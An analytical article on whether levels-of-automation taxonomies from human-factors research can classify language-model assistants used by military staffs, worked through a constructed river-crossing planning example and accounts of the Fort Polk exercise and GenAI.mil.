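# Levels-of-automation taxonomies applied to language-model staff assistants

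## The two taxonomies and the staff assistants they are asked to classify

A levels-of-automation taxonomy classifies machines by their level of automation, which is how much of a task, or of one part of it, the machine does and how much say the person keeps. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, devised such taxonomies because the word "automated" covers too much. An autopilot that holds altitude leaves the pilot with a very different job from one that lands the aircraft.

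The two best-known taxonomies share an author, the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) lists ten levels, from a computer that gives no help to one that acts and ignores the human. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) keeps a ten-level list but divides automated work into four stages and gives each stage its own level.

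Both taxonomies are decades older than the language models that military staffs now use. In a single answer, such a model can summarise the day's reports, estimate what the enemy will do, recommend a choice and draft the resulting order. The people who design, buy or approve these assistants still need a way to state how much of the work a machine should do, and levels of automation are the existing terms for this. Whether those terms fit depends first on the work a staff does.

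### The work of a staff

A brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, has a staff of officers who help its commander plan. They read the incoming orders and reports, work out what these require, prepare options and write the orders for the battalions. In the US Army, the staff follows the seven-step military decision-making process: receipt of the mission, mission analysis, the development, analysis, comparison and approval of courses of action, and production of the order. Mission analysis means finding out what the higher headquarters wants, whether stated or implied, and what limits it has set. A course of action is one possible way to carry out the mission. Early in the process, the staff also sends a warning order, a preliminary notice that lets subordinate units start preparing before the full order is written.

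In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, three captains on the staff of the 3rd Brigade, 101st Airborne Division, described how they brought AI tools into this process during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. One tool extracted tasks, constraints and deadlines from the division's order, and the brigade published its warning order within an hour. Another produced a structured draft of the mission analysis. Later, the lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation at the map for twenty minutes while a transcription tool recorded him. Half an hour after that, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade order. The staff wrote three complete orders this way, each in roughly 23 hours.

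The captains kept the tools out of one step, building the courses of action, which the plans officer, the commander and the operations officer did by hand. Nobody asked a model to select the decisive operation, accept risk or sign an order. This is a participants' account with no comparison staff working unaided, so the time savings are hard to judge from it. It does give quite specific evidence that a working staff chose to use the tools for reading and drafting and to leave the choices to officers.

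### What a staff assistant is

A staff assistant is a language-model system that helps staff officers read, analyse, plan and draft. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a text plausibly, a word or part of a word at a time. The officer types a request and usually attaches documents. The system gives the model the request and the documents, or the passages that seem relevant, and the model generates an answer. It generates summaries, forecasts, recommendations and orders by the same mechanism, with no separate component for analysis or recommendation, so an officer can ask for any or all of them by changing a sentence in the request.

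The same mechanism produces fluent mistakes. In the drafts at Fort Polk, the captains found wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that coordinate movement), names of control measures that did not exist in the original order, and travel times off by thirty to sixty minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors because they checked the drafts. The assistant on the US military's own platform reminds users to double-check everything it provides, according to Joint Base San Antonio's account of the launch.

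That platform, GenAI.mil, is the source of the best figures on use. The US Defense Department, also called the Department of War, opened it on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government, according to *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), an announcement from its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). The platform offers chat, file uploads and answers drawn from the user's documents, and by May 2026 users had uploaded more than 6.9 million documents (CDO Magazine, 2026). On 23 June 2026, CDAO (2026) put the number of people who had used it at over 1.6 million. Three months later, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported a senior official's figure of 1.7 million out of 3 million personnel, about half a million of whom used generative AI nearly every day. Two days after that, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in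 one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a figure of over 2 million, which is difficult to reconcile with a total of 1.7 million. All these counts include people who fill in travel forms, so they don't show how many users plan operations.

On 31 August 2026 the department added two more models, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a dispute over contract terms had kept Anthropic's Claude off the platform. All three available models are cleared for Impact Level 5, the department's cloud-security standard for sensitive but unclassified data. The Department of War's release on ChatGPT Mil lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as the document-heavy work the model supports. Planning is therefore an approved use, at least where the documents are unclassified. According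 to Harper, officials also intend to put frontier models on the secret and top-secret networks. Most operational planning happens on networks of that kind.

### The ten-level scale

The table gives the scale in the wording of Parasuraman and colleagues, which most later writers use. The 1978 report has a fuller version that also covers who requests the options and who selects them. The table's right-hand column adds what each level leaves to the person.

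| Level | The computer | The person's remaining say |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | offers no assistance: human must take all decisions and actions | everything |
| 2 | offers a complete set of decision/action alternatives | chooses from all of them |
| 3 | narrows the selection down to a few | chooses from the few |
| 4 | suggests one alternative | takes it or leaves it, and carries it out |
| 5 | executes that suggestion if the human approves | approves or refuses |
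| 6 | allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution | can stop it in time |
| 7 | executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human | learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | informs the human only if asked | can ask afterwards |
| 9 | informs the human only if it, the computer, decides to | may never learn of it |
| 10 | decides everything, acts autonomously, ignoring the human | none |

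The steps between levels change different things. From level 2 to level 4, the list of options shrinks. At level 5 the computer also carries out its proposal once the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the levels differ only in what the person finds out afterwards.

This ordering made good sense for the machines Sheridan and Verplank studied. At MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory, they worked on the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially the vehicles' manipulator arms and sensors. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, murky water hampered cameras, and nobody could yet build a robot to do varied undersea jobs by itself. The practical solution was to put a modest computer between the operator and the arm. The operator would then plan, give instructions, watch and step in when necessary.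 Engineers call this supervisory control.

A system under construction in the same laboratory illustrates what "executes" meant there. The operator could record a string of commands for taking a nut off a bolt and another for putting it in a box, save both under one button, and press it whenever the job came up again. The operator could take control back from the computer by pulling on the control stick or pressing STOP. In a system like this, levels correspond to visible events, so an observer can tell level 5 from level 6 by watching whether the arm waits for the operator's approval or starts by itself when the time for a veto runs out.

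### The four-stage model

By 2000 the pressing cases were in cockpits and air traffic control, where computers not only moved things but also filtered data, predicted conflicts between aircraft and proposed manoeuvres. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore started from a simplified account of how people handle information (they take it in, make sense of it, choose and respond) and defined a kind of automation for each step.

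*Information acquisition* means gathering and registering data, including sorting, filtering and highlighting it. A tool automates this stage for a staff when it collects every overnight report that mentions a river and puts the most urgent on top.

*Information analysis* means drawing inferences from the data by combining items, estimating what they mean, and predicting what comes next. For example, a staff tool might take the same reports and estimate where the enemy's reserve will be at dusk.

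*Decision selection* is the choice among alternatives. A tool that compares two supply routes and names the better one does this.

*Action implementation* means carrying out the choice. After the commander approves an order, a tool can automate this last stage by sending the order to the battalions and logging their receipts.

Each stage has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, and a system's four levels make up its stage profile. For example, the collision-avoidance equipment on an airliner tracks nearby aircraft, predicts whether one will come too close and instructs the pilot to climb or descend, but in most aircraft the pilot flies the manoeuvre. Its profile is high on the first three stages and low on the fourth. At Fort Polk, the tool that extracted tasks and deadlines from the division's order would rate high on acquisition and perhaps moderate on analysis, with no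 automation of the other two stages. Some writers now hold that generative AI automates all four stages.

Parasuraman and colleagues applied the ten levels to the third stage, decision selection, and described the other stages on a continuum from low to high without ten numbered steps. Strictly, then, calling something "a level 4 system" describes how it takes part in a choice but not how it gathered and interpreted the information behind that choice.

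Unlike the 1978 list by itself, the 2000 paper also provides a method for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The designer proposes a level of automation for each stage, then evaluates the proposal first by its effects on human performance and then by secondary criteria such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action.

### The crossing-site request

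The following example is constructed. No staff sent this request and no assistant gave this answer, though most of the pieces have counterparts in the Fort Polk account. A brigade on a training exercise has to cross a river, and it has two possible sites, one in the north and one in the south. Because it is an exercise, the documents are unclassified and an officer may give them to an assistant. The officer uploads the base order from division, its intelligence annex (the part that describes the enemy and the terrain) and a day of reports, 46 in all, and writes:

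> "I have attached the division order, the intelligence annex and the reports since yesterday morning. Which of the two crossing sites should the brigade use tomorrow night? Draft the warning order to the battalions."

One answer comes back. In a short version, with numbers added to its sentences, it reads:

1. The reports show steady enemy traffic on the southern approach road and almost none in the north.
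2. The river is 70 metres wide at the northern site and 110 metres wide at the southern site.
3. The enemy most likely expects a crossing in the south and keeps its reserve there, about 40 minutes from the northern site.
4. The brigade should cross at the northern site.
5. The narrower river and the distance from the enemy reserve outweigh the longer approach march.
6. Warning order: the brigade crosses at the northern site tomorrow night and seizes the road junction on the far bank.
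7. The 1st Battalion leads, and the engineer company moves its bridging equipment to the northern assembly area by 1800 tomorrow.
8. Battalions begin reconnaissance of their routes on receipt of this order.

The officer asked for a choice of site and a draft. The assistant also included a summary of the reports and an assessment of the enemy because the recommendation needs support. The assistant cannot send anything. Its answer is text on a screen, and the battalions receive an order only if the officer copies it out, obtains whatever approval the brigade requires and transmits it.

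One of the 46 reports is from a patrol that found at 0540 that the far bank at the northern site was too soft for heavy vehicles after rain. The answer omits this report. An officer who reads only the answer's eight sentences cannot know the report exists, even though every sentence may accurately reflect the other 45 reports and the annex.

The captains at Fort Polk used AI to read the higher order and draft warning orders, but did not let it write courses of action. Sentence 4 deliberately goes further by including a recommendation, because the upper half of the 2000 paper's vocabulary presupposes one and an officer short of time can get one by adding a single question to a request for a summary.

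### Four classification tests

The captains advised brigades to write into unit procedures a ban on AI authorship of certain products, such as the commander's intent, unless a human explicitly validates them. Such a rule works only if people can recognise when an assistant has reached the limit. Asking the same four questions about the ten-level scale and the four-stage model shows whether each taxonomy can support such rules.

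1. Does every assistant get a place?
2. Does it get only one place?
3. Is the place stable?
4. Does the place predict human performance?

A taxonomy fails the first test if an assistant does something consequential that fits no level or stage. It fails the second if two careful people apply the same definitions to the same crossing-site answer and assign it different levels, both defensible. Disagreement over borderline cases is tolerable in any classification, but it is more serious when it concerns a boundary that a rule depends on, such as the one between suggesting and executing.

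Whether a classification would stay accurate was hardly a question for the undersea arm, because its functions did not change until an engineer or operator reprogrammed it. An approving authority who classifies a staff assistant in January needs the classification to still describe what officers are using in March, and to hold from the start of a long conversation to its end. If the assistant's place in the taxonomy shifts with each request, the classification describes only a single request rather than the system.

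The fourth test is the most demanding, and Parasuraman and colleagues set it for themselves when they made human performance the primary criterion of design. A designer who knows an assistant's place in the taxonomy should be able to predict something about the officer who works with it, such as how heavy the workload will be, whether the officer will notice that the recommendation in sentence 4 is wrong, and how well the staff will plan when the network fails. A taxonomy could pass the first three tests and still fail this one. Sorting aircraft by colour, for example, would be complete, unambiguous and stable, but it would not show how they fly. A taxonomy is less likely to pass the fourth test while failing the others. An experimenter measuring how officers perform at level 4 has to know that they are working at level 4, which requires the taxonomy to have done reasonably well on the second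 and third tests.

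## Placing one answer on the ten-level scale

The recommendation in the crossing-site answer is easy to place on the ten-level scale. Sentence 4 recommends one site, the officer can accept or reject it, and the assistant has no means of carrying it out, so the sentence is at level 4. The rest of the answer is much harder to place.

### Three variables on one line

The scale combines three variables that a designer could set separately: the number of options offered, the consent needed to act, and what the machine reports afterwards. The machine might offer no options, all of them, a few or one. The person might carry out the action, approve it, have time to veto it or have no say. The machine might report what it did always, on request, at its own discretion or never. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. Many are absurd, but some of those missing from the scale's ten levels are ordinary.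 For example, a tool that offers three convoy routes and books the first if nobody has chosen by 1800 is at level 3 by its options and level 6 by its consent rule.

For staff work, the bigger gap is in the third variable, what the person is told. The scale includes this only from level 7, after the machine has acted. Level 4 doesn't distinguish between suggestions by how much the officer learns about their basis. A recommendation with an index of all 46 reports behind it gets the same number as the bare words "cross in the north".

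Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, divide the scale's mix of functions differently, into work on the task and teamwork. Getting options, selecting one and starting the action are work on the task, which one party could do alone. Requesting options, approving an action and telling the other party about it are teamwork. They also doubt that the levels form an order. If the party that gets the options can filter them, and the party that selects has no independent way to learn what they are, it is hard to say which one holds the power, even though selecting seems like the more important job.

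### The three-page table of 1978

According to Johnson and colleagues, the original table in Sheridan and Verplank's report ran to three pages. One column described the interaction in words, a second listed what the human did, and a third listed what the computer did. Arrows between the second and third columns showed what each had to do before the other could go on. For example, at level 6 the human could request options and a selection, while the computer got the options, selected an action, warned the human in plenty of time to stop it, and started it. A footnote allowed for other variations.

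The 2000 list dropped the human column, which included the human's requests. This omission makes a staff assistant harder to classify, because the officer's request largely determines whether the answer contains a recommendation.

The 2000 wording also changed level 1. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes the lowest levels of the 1978 version as those where the human does everything up to the point where the computer takes over to carry out the decision. In the 2000 wording, the computer at level 1 "offers no assistance". This difference affects where to place the Fort Polk plans officer, whose spoken plan a tool turned into a draft order. The officer made the decisions and the tool did the writing, which is close to the old level 1. The case doesn't fit the new level 1 because the tool helped, and it doesn't fit any higher level because the tool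 offered no alternatives.

The third loss was the title's restriction to a single step. The 1978 table covered decision making "for a single elemental decisive step". The heading of the 2000 table, as reproduced by MITRE, a US research organisation, still referred to "Decision and Action Selection" but dropped the restriction. Later researchers applied the levels to entire systems. Johnson and colleagues quote Sheridan's remark that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected. He evidently didn't regard the wording as fixed. The version he presented to air traffic controllers in *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) has nine levels. At level 3, the computer "prioritizes" the alternatives instead of narrowing them down, so even the lowest-ranked option stays on the list.

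Sheridan and Verplank also distinguished between sharing control and trading it, which the ten levels leave out. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, quote their definitions, under which human and computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time and trade it when they work on it at different times. In their scheme, a computer sharing control can relieve the operator by making the work easier, or extend what the operator can do, while a computer trading control can back up the operator or replace them.

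The crossing-site request is a trade of control, in which the officer hands over the reading of 46 reports and gets it back finished, with nothing to watch in between. De Winter and colleagues also describe a stricter view, on which decision support never counts as shared control because the machine makes a one-sided suggestion and the human then decides and acts. On either view, the officer hands over the reports and the assistant hands back an answer, and level 4 describes only the second handover.

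### Coding the answer

Level 4 is a good fit for sentence 4. If the officer had asked for three ways to cross (north, south, or a feint in the south with the main crossing in the north), the same model with the same reports would have produced a level 3 answer. The level here depends on the request as much as on the system, so an officer's follow-up questions can change it.

Level 2 is harder to reach than its low number suggests, because it requires a complete set of alternatives. In the undersea laboratory, eight buttons recalled the operator's saved routines, so anyone could check that a menu of them was complete by counting. The brigade has two crossing sites, but it could also cross at both, wait a night, or send one battalion ahead on foot. An assistant can head its list "all options", but the officer cannot tell whether it is complete without working through the problem from scratch,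 which is the work the officer wanted help with. In *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor*, a taxonomy of work done with generative AI, Doshi and Moore (2025) similarly note that it may be difficult to assess whether an ill-defined output, such as a mind map, is comprehensive. An assistant asked for every option may well give only a few, which is a level 3 answer, even if it labels the list complete.

The draft order in sentences 6 to 8 is harder to place. The officer asked for a draft, but the assistant wrote it for the northern site before anyone had accepted that site. If "executes" means sending the order, the assistant has executed nothing and the draft stays at level 4. If writing the order counts as carrying out the choice, the assistant went ahead and the officer found out afterwards, which is level 7. This question never arose with the undersea arm, which either moved or stayed still, but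 it does arise with a staff, whose main product is documents.

Level 4 is the better reading because a draft binds nobody until an officer sends it. The other reading has some support, since sentence 7 puts the 1st Battalion in the lead and sets a deadline of 1800. The officer had raised neither, and both look settled in a finished order.

### The decisions inside the summary

The first decision was which of the 46 reports the answer would draw on. The answer contains nothing from the patrol report about the soft bank. The system may have passed the model only the passages that seemed relevant and left this report out, or the model may have received the report and generated an answer without it. The officer cannot tell which. "Decision" here means only that the report could have been included or left out, and was left out. The software need not have done anything like a person weighing the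 report and rejecting it.

A coder could treat the assistant's omission of reports as a decisive step in its own right, since nothing in the 1978 title rules this out. (The four-stage model would count it as information acquisition and give it a separate level.) The officer saw no alternatives, gave no approval and had no time for a veto. The omission took effect when the answer appeared, and the answer did not mention it. That resembles level 9, where the computer informs the human only if it decides to, or level 10, where it ignores the human. A third coder could argue for level 8, where the computer informs the human only if asked, because the officer might ask which reports the assistant had left out and get a correct reply. The choice between these levels depends on how the assistant would reply, and the officer has not asked.

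The omission also weakens the code for sentence 4. At level 4 the officer can refuse the suggestion, and formally the officer still can, but the best reason for refusing was in the patrol report. Johnson and colleagues worried about a machine that filters the options. Here the officer still sees both options but no longer sees the evidence against one of them.

The model makes many such decisions, including whether to include each of the 46 reports and each detail within them. In sentence 3 it chooses one account of what the enemy expects, and in sentence 5 it decides how much a longer march should count against a narrower river. An officer can at least dispute those two choices, because they appear in the answer. A coder who went through the whole answer would record one recommendation at level 4 and several dozen unstated selections near the top of the scale.

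### Whether a search engine does the same

Spam filters discard messages without asking, and search engines rank most matches so low that few people look at them. A captain who briefs from a stack of reports also leaves things out. If silent selection is enough to put a tool at level 9, that level will include many harmless tools, and a level 9 rating will not be useful as a warning.

This criticism of the scale is correct. The scale never had a good way to treat selection that comes before a choice, a fault that predates language models. Selection is also unavoidable. In a keynote printed in *1988 Workshop on Human-Machine Symbiotic Systems Proceedings* (Parker and Weisbin, 1989), Sheridan pointed out that a computer can produce estimates of a situation too complicated for a person to comprehend, so much of the information must be removed before a person sees it. An officer who uploads 46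 reports is asking the assistant to make that selection.

Fluent prose makes the officer less likely to notice that a report has been left out. A search for the northern site returns a list of reports. The patrol's report may be thirtieth, but the officer can see that the list continues that far, and a second search for "bank" would bring the report up. A spam filter usually keeps a folder of what it removed. A prose summary shows no trace of what it omitted. Sentence 1 begins "The reports show", which would read the same whether the summary drew on 45 reports or 46. With search results, the officer still has to read the reports, but a summary replaces that reading, and this one leads straight into a conclusion. Because sentences 1 to 3 all favour the north, they seem to present the whole case.

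Sheridan raised the problem of fluency in the same keynote, using the example of Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's early program that imitated a psychiatrist by repeating the user's words in plausible sentences. It could convince people for several minutes. Current models are far more capable, and much of what they write about a set of reports is right, but a well-formed paragraph is not evidence that the model left nothing out.

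The briefing captain is the hardest comparison to answer because a briefing is also fluent prose. But an officer can ask the captain what the briefing left out, and the captain will probably remember a report about soft ground or admit to not having got to it. An assistant asked the same question generates new text, which may name the missing report or omit it again. How much this difference matters in practice is uncertain. Doshi and Moore argue that errors of omission are hard to assess in ill-defined output, but they don't test this or measure how much more often people overlook an omission in prose than in a list.

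An assistant could close part of the gap by listing, below its answer, the reports it had not used. The omission would then move from level 9 to level 7, because the officer would hear of it afterwards, but the level of sentence 4 would not change. The assistant would still not disclose details it had dropped from inside a report. Even so, the change supports a complaint in Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the ten levels represent only situations in which more automation means less human control. Shneiderman puts automation and control on separate axes and wants designers to aim high on both. An assistant that also lists unused reports does more of the work and gives the officer more control, but the level of its recommendation stays the same.

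### A scale with two decision-makers

Doshi and Moore revise the scale more directly. They separate the party that has the right to decide from the party that contributes, and either can be the human or the AI. There are ten types of contribution on each side, twenty in all. The table applies them to the choice of site, with related types sharing a row.

| Contributor's part | The officer decides | The assistant decides |
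|---|---|---|
| Offers many options, a few or one | assistant proposes sites | officer proposes sites |
| Approves | assistant must clear the officer's choice | officer must clear the assistant's choice |
| Can veto | assistant can block the choice | officer can block the choice |
| Hears of it always, on request, or if the decider wishes | assistant learns which site | officer learns which site |
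| Does not hear of it | assistant never learns | officer never learns |
| Gives no assistance | officer works alone | assistant works alone |

Some of the unfamiliar cells describe real possibilities. After errors like those at Fort Polk, a brigade could require a tool to check the unit designations before any order goes out, which would make an officer's decision subject to the machine's approval. The older scale has no level for that. The right-hand column also covers an officer who supplies candidate sites and lets the assistant pick.

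The mirrored scale also improves on the older ten-level scale by separating two kinds of level that the older one runs together without marking the change. At levels 2 to 4 (the middle column), the machine contributes options and the person decides. From level 5 upwards (the right-hand column), the machine has made the choice, and the person approves it, vetoes it or hears about it.

It still does not repair the main fault. Each column runs from options through consent to information, so the variables remain combined in one sequence and the convoy tool still falls between two types. The coder must also know who holds the right to decide, and here that puts one answer in both columns. The officer holds the right to choose the site, so sentence 4 is a case of a single option from the AI. Nobody assigned the right to leave out the patrol report, but the assistant in effect exercised it without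 informing the human. Doshi and Moore nickname this type WOPR, after the computer in the film *WarGames* that began a missile launch sequence without telling anyone.

Their taxonomy is more useful outside this scale. It treats the need to check work as a separate dimension and distinguishes checking the output from checking the process that produced it. Reading the eight sentences closely checks the output, but the officer would find the patrol report only by checking the process, for example by comparing the answer with the original reports.

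### Results on the first two tests

The first classification test is whether every assistant gets a place, and the ten-level scale fails it. The tool at Fort Polk that extracted tasks and deadlines from the division's order gave a lot of help, so it isn't at level 1, but it offered no alternatives and executed nothing, so it isn't at any other level either. Rating the tool on the selections it made without telling its users would put a modest reading aid at level 9 or 10, beside machines that ignore their operators, and hardly anyone would find that useful.

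The second test is whether an assistant gets only one place on the scale, and the result depends on what the coder is classifying. Other software has a milder form of this difficulty. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied the ten levels to programs in which user and software both help to build and explore charts. It found only five levels in use and one program that worked at more than one level. In that program, the reviewers could assign a separate level to the module that suggested a single next step. The crossing-site answer, by contrast, comes from one model in one pass, and careful coders can defend level 4 for the recommendation, 4 or 7 for the draft order, and anything from 8 to 10 for the missing report.

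The scale gives a single, defensible result if the coder first names one decision and says what would count as executing it. This restores the scale's original restriction to a "single elemental decisive step". If the decision is the choice of crossing site, and execution means that the battalions receive the order, the answer is at level 4. A brigade rule of "no assistant above level 4" that didn't name a decision would both permit the crossing-site answer because of its recommendation and forbid it because of its summary.

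## Dividing one answer into four stages

The four-stage model gives a system four levels instead of one, so a coder no longer has to give a single number to an answer that reads, interprets, recommends and drafts. It can also classify the Fort Polk tool that extracted tasks from the division's order, which did not fit anywhere on the ten-level scale. But having four numbers makes systems harder to compare, and someone has to decide which part of the answer belongs to which stage.

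### Comparing stage profiles

A stage profile has the form (a1, a2, a3, a4), where a1 is the level of automation in information acquisition, a2 in information analysis, a3 in decision selection and a4 in action implementation. An example needs only four grades per stage: 0 for none, 1 for low, 2 for moderate and 3 for high. These grades are ordinal, which means they give only an order. The step from 0 to 1 may add a different amount of automation than the step from 2 to 3, and a 2 for analysis may not equal a 2 for decision selection.

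Suppose the brigade can choose between two assistants for the river crossing. A reading assistant goes through all 46 reports, picks out those that matter for the river and estimates where the enemy's reserve is, but recommends nothing. Its profile is (3, 2, 0, 0). An advising assistant gets five reports that the officer has already chosen, highlights the important lines, compares the sites briefly and recommends one. Its profile is (1, 1, 2, 0).

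One system has more automation than another if and only if it is at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more. The reading assistant is higher on acquisition and analysis, and the advising assistant is higher on decision selection, so neither has more automation than the other. The assistant that answered the crossing-site request scores about (3, 2, 2, 0). It has more automation than either of them because it matches or exceeds both at every stage.

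Mathematicians call this a partial order. Four grades and four stages give 256 possible profiles and 32,640 pairs of profiles, of which the rule ranks only 9,744, or about 30%. The share will differ among assistants on sale, because they aren't spread evenly over the 256 profiles, but a buyer will probably find many pairs that the rule can't rank.

Adding up the grades can't reliably rank the two assistants, because the grades only express an order. With the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3, the reading assistant scores 5 and the advising assistant 4. The labels 0, 4, 5 and 6 express the same order, but with them the reading assistant scores 11 and the advising assistant 13, which reverses the ranking. Averages and weighted totals have the same defect. The combined ordering known as degree of automation adds a rule that a later stage counts as more, which ranks some pairs that would otherwise stay unranked.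 It doesn't rank this pair, because the reading assistant has the higher level and the advising assistant has the later stage.

A profile allows a rule about a single stage, such as "no automation of decision selection" (a3 = 0). This rule is close to the practice at Fort Polk, and no single number on the ten-level scale could express it.

### Coding the eight sentences

A rule of that kind works only if people can recognise decision selection. The table assigns each sentence of the crossing-site answer to the stage that fits it best.

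| Sentence | Best-fitting stage | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Steady enemy traffic in the south, almost none in the north | acquisition | "steady" already interprets a day of sightings |
| 2. River 70 metres wide in the north, 110 in the south | acquisition | none in the wording |
| 3. Enemy expects a southern crossing; reserve 40 minutes from the northern site | analysis | the reserve's position may be a plain fact from the annex |
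| 4. Cross at the northern site | decision selection | none |
| 5. Narrower river and distance from the reserve outweigh the longer march | decision selection | gives the reasons as well as the weighing |
| 6. Warning order: cross in the north, seize the road junction | decision selection, repeated | the junction may come from division or may be new |
| 7. 1st Battalion leads; bridging equipment moves by 1800 | decision selection | has the form of an instruction |
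| 8. Battalions begin reconnaissance on receipt | decision selection | has the form of an instruction |

Sentences 7 and 8 belong in that column because the full name of the third stage in the 2000 paper is "decision and action selection", and these sentences select actions by setting who leads, what moves and by when. Although they are orders, they don't belong under action, because nobody has moved anything yet.

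The answer leaves out the patrol's report of the soft bank, so the table has no row for it. Because the omission belongs to information acquisition, it doesn't raise the recommendation's rating to 9, but a coder has no sentence to assign for it.

The coding breaks down at the border between analysis and decision selection, because one sentence can do both. If the brigade forbids recommendations, the officer might ask only for a comparison of the two sites, and the assistant might write, "The northern site is less exposed." This is analysis, because it concerns what the enemy can see and reach, and an intelligence officer could check it. It also partly selects a site, because it names the better of the two on a criterion that the assistant introduced. "The southern site has firmer ground" would be just as factual, given the patrol's report, but would favour the other site.

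One possible test is whether the sentence can be checked without knowing the commander's priorities. Sentence 5 fails because whether a short river crossing outweighs a long march depends on what the commander is willing to risk. "Less exposed" passes once the staff agrees on what the exposure is to. The test works for single sentences, but it doesn't cover the choice of which true sentences to print. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, an article on generative AI and the feeling of being in control of one's decisions, locates the influence of these systems in that choice: which options stand out, how the trade-offs appear, and which justifications seem coherent. An assistant can therefore word every sentence so that it scores zero on decision selection and still leave the officer with only one site worth considering.

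### Action specification and action implementation

*GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, 2026) claims that generative AI automates all four stages simultaneously: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action specification. The preprint presents this as an application of the 2000 framework, but the fourth stage in that framework is action implementation.

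Specifying an action means describing it in enough detail that somebody could do it, and implementing it means doing it. For much everyday use, the difference hardly matters. If a person asks for a cover letter, the text is most of the product, and little remains except to send it. For a staff, the remaining step carries the commander's authority. The crossing-site assistant drafts a warning order but cannot transmit it. If the fourth stage is specification, the assistant's profile is roughly (3, 2, 2, 3), and the claim by Pak and colleagues that all four stages are automated holds. If the fourth stage is implementation, as in the 2000 model, the profile is (3, 2, 2, 0), and the claim is false of this assistant because it automates only three stages.

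*AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a scoping review of software that helps hospitals establish which drugs a patient is really taking, applies the model more narrowly. It maps the three core tasks (gathering the medication data, finding discrepancies and deciding what to do about them) onto the first three stages. Implementation falls outside the core tasks, and the review's examples of it are updating medication lists, telling the care team and educating patients. Updating a medication list involves writing, as drafting an order does, but the list is a record that people act on, whereas a draft order on one officer's screen is not.

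The substitution has some merit, though. The tool at Fort Polk turned the plans officer's talk into a draft brigade order, but recording the speech was the only part of that work the 2000 stages cover, so the tool's profile would be close to (0, 0, 0, 0). The 2000 model came from cockpits and control rooms, where execution closely follows a choice, and it has no separate stage for the long document a staff writes between the two. Action specification covers that writing, but it would work better as a fifth stage than as a new name for the fourth, because a buyer needs to know both whether an assistant can write an order and whether it can send one.

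Specification, or filling in the plan, would involve further choices even if it were counted as a fifth stage. The drafts at Fort Polk contained control measures that nobody had ordered, and sentence 7 of the crossing-site answer puts a battalion in the lead.

Taxonomies written for language models have the same problem. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (2026) defines four levels of autonomy: assisted, guided, supervised and fully automated. At the guided level the model recommends and the human executes, which fits sentence 4. At the fully automated level the model executes decisions or generates artifacts without human confirmation. The draft order is an artifact, and the assistant generated it without anyone confirming the choice of site. Read literally, these definitions put a harmless draft two levels above the recommendation it follows from.

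Pak and colleagues also doubt whether the classic effects of automation, established with trained operators in bounded domains, carry over to generative AI. This doubt applies whatever the fourth stage is called.

### Task steps, passages and computations

People who argue about whether an assistant "has" the four stages often mean different things by "stage". They may mean a step in the person's task, such as finding the reports that matter, or a passage in the answer, such as the sentences about the enemy's intentions. They may also mean a separate computation in the machine, with its own input and an output that the next computation uses.

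In older equipment, the machine's computations, the signals it gave the operator and the steps of the human task usually matched. An airliner's collision-avoidance system runs its computations in the order of the stages and gives the pilot separate signals for traffic and for the instruction to climb. Both signals correspond to steps the pilot would otherwise take alone. An engineer could test the tracking separately from the part that selects the manoeuvre. With a staff assistant, the three do not match because of how it produces its text.

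Some assistants begin with retrieval. The system cuts the officer's documents into passages, scores each for its similarity to the request, and gives the model only the highest-scoring ones. A patrol report about mud may score poorly against a question about crossing sites if it uses different words. Other systems give the model the whole documents if they are short enough. Either way, the model receives one long text containing the supplier's standing instructions, the documents or passages, and the officer's request.

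From there it works token by token, a token being a word or part of a word. The model passes the whole text through many layers of calculation, and at each layer every position can draw on the positions before it. The result is a probability for each possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, write the state before step t as

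s_t = x ∘ a₁ ∘ … ∘ a_(t−1),

where x is the prompt, the a's are the steps of text so far, and ∘ means joining them end to end. The model generates the next step from that whole string.

When the model generates sentence 4, it has sentences 1 to 3 and all the supplied documents available. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes between information that reaches the answer through the written reasoning and information that reaches it directly from the prompt. If the division order mentioned that the commander had liked the northern site in an earlier exercise, that remark could sway the recommendation toward that site without appearing anywhere in the assessment.

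The order of the passages is weak evidence that they correspond to separate stages. Army writing normally puts the main point first, and an officer could ask for the recommendation at the top. The model would then generate "cross at the northern site" before any analysis, and would generate the analysis from a text that already contained the recommendation. A coder who treats passages as stages would record the same stages in a different order. Only retrieval is a separate computation, with an output that somebody could log and inspect. They could find in that log that retrieval had dropped the patrol's report, but there is no such log to check if the model received the report and generated an answer without using it.

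### Whether visible reasoning shows what determined the answer

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer, and some systems show these steps to the user. If this text recorded how the model reached its conclusion, an officer could read it to see whether the model made an assessment before it made a choice. Research from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on whether it does, and the results depend largely on how hard the question the model is answering is.

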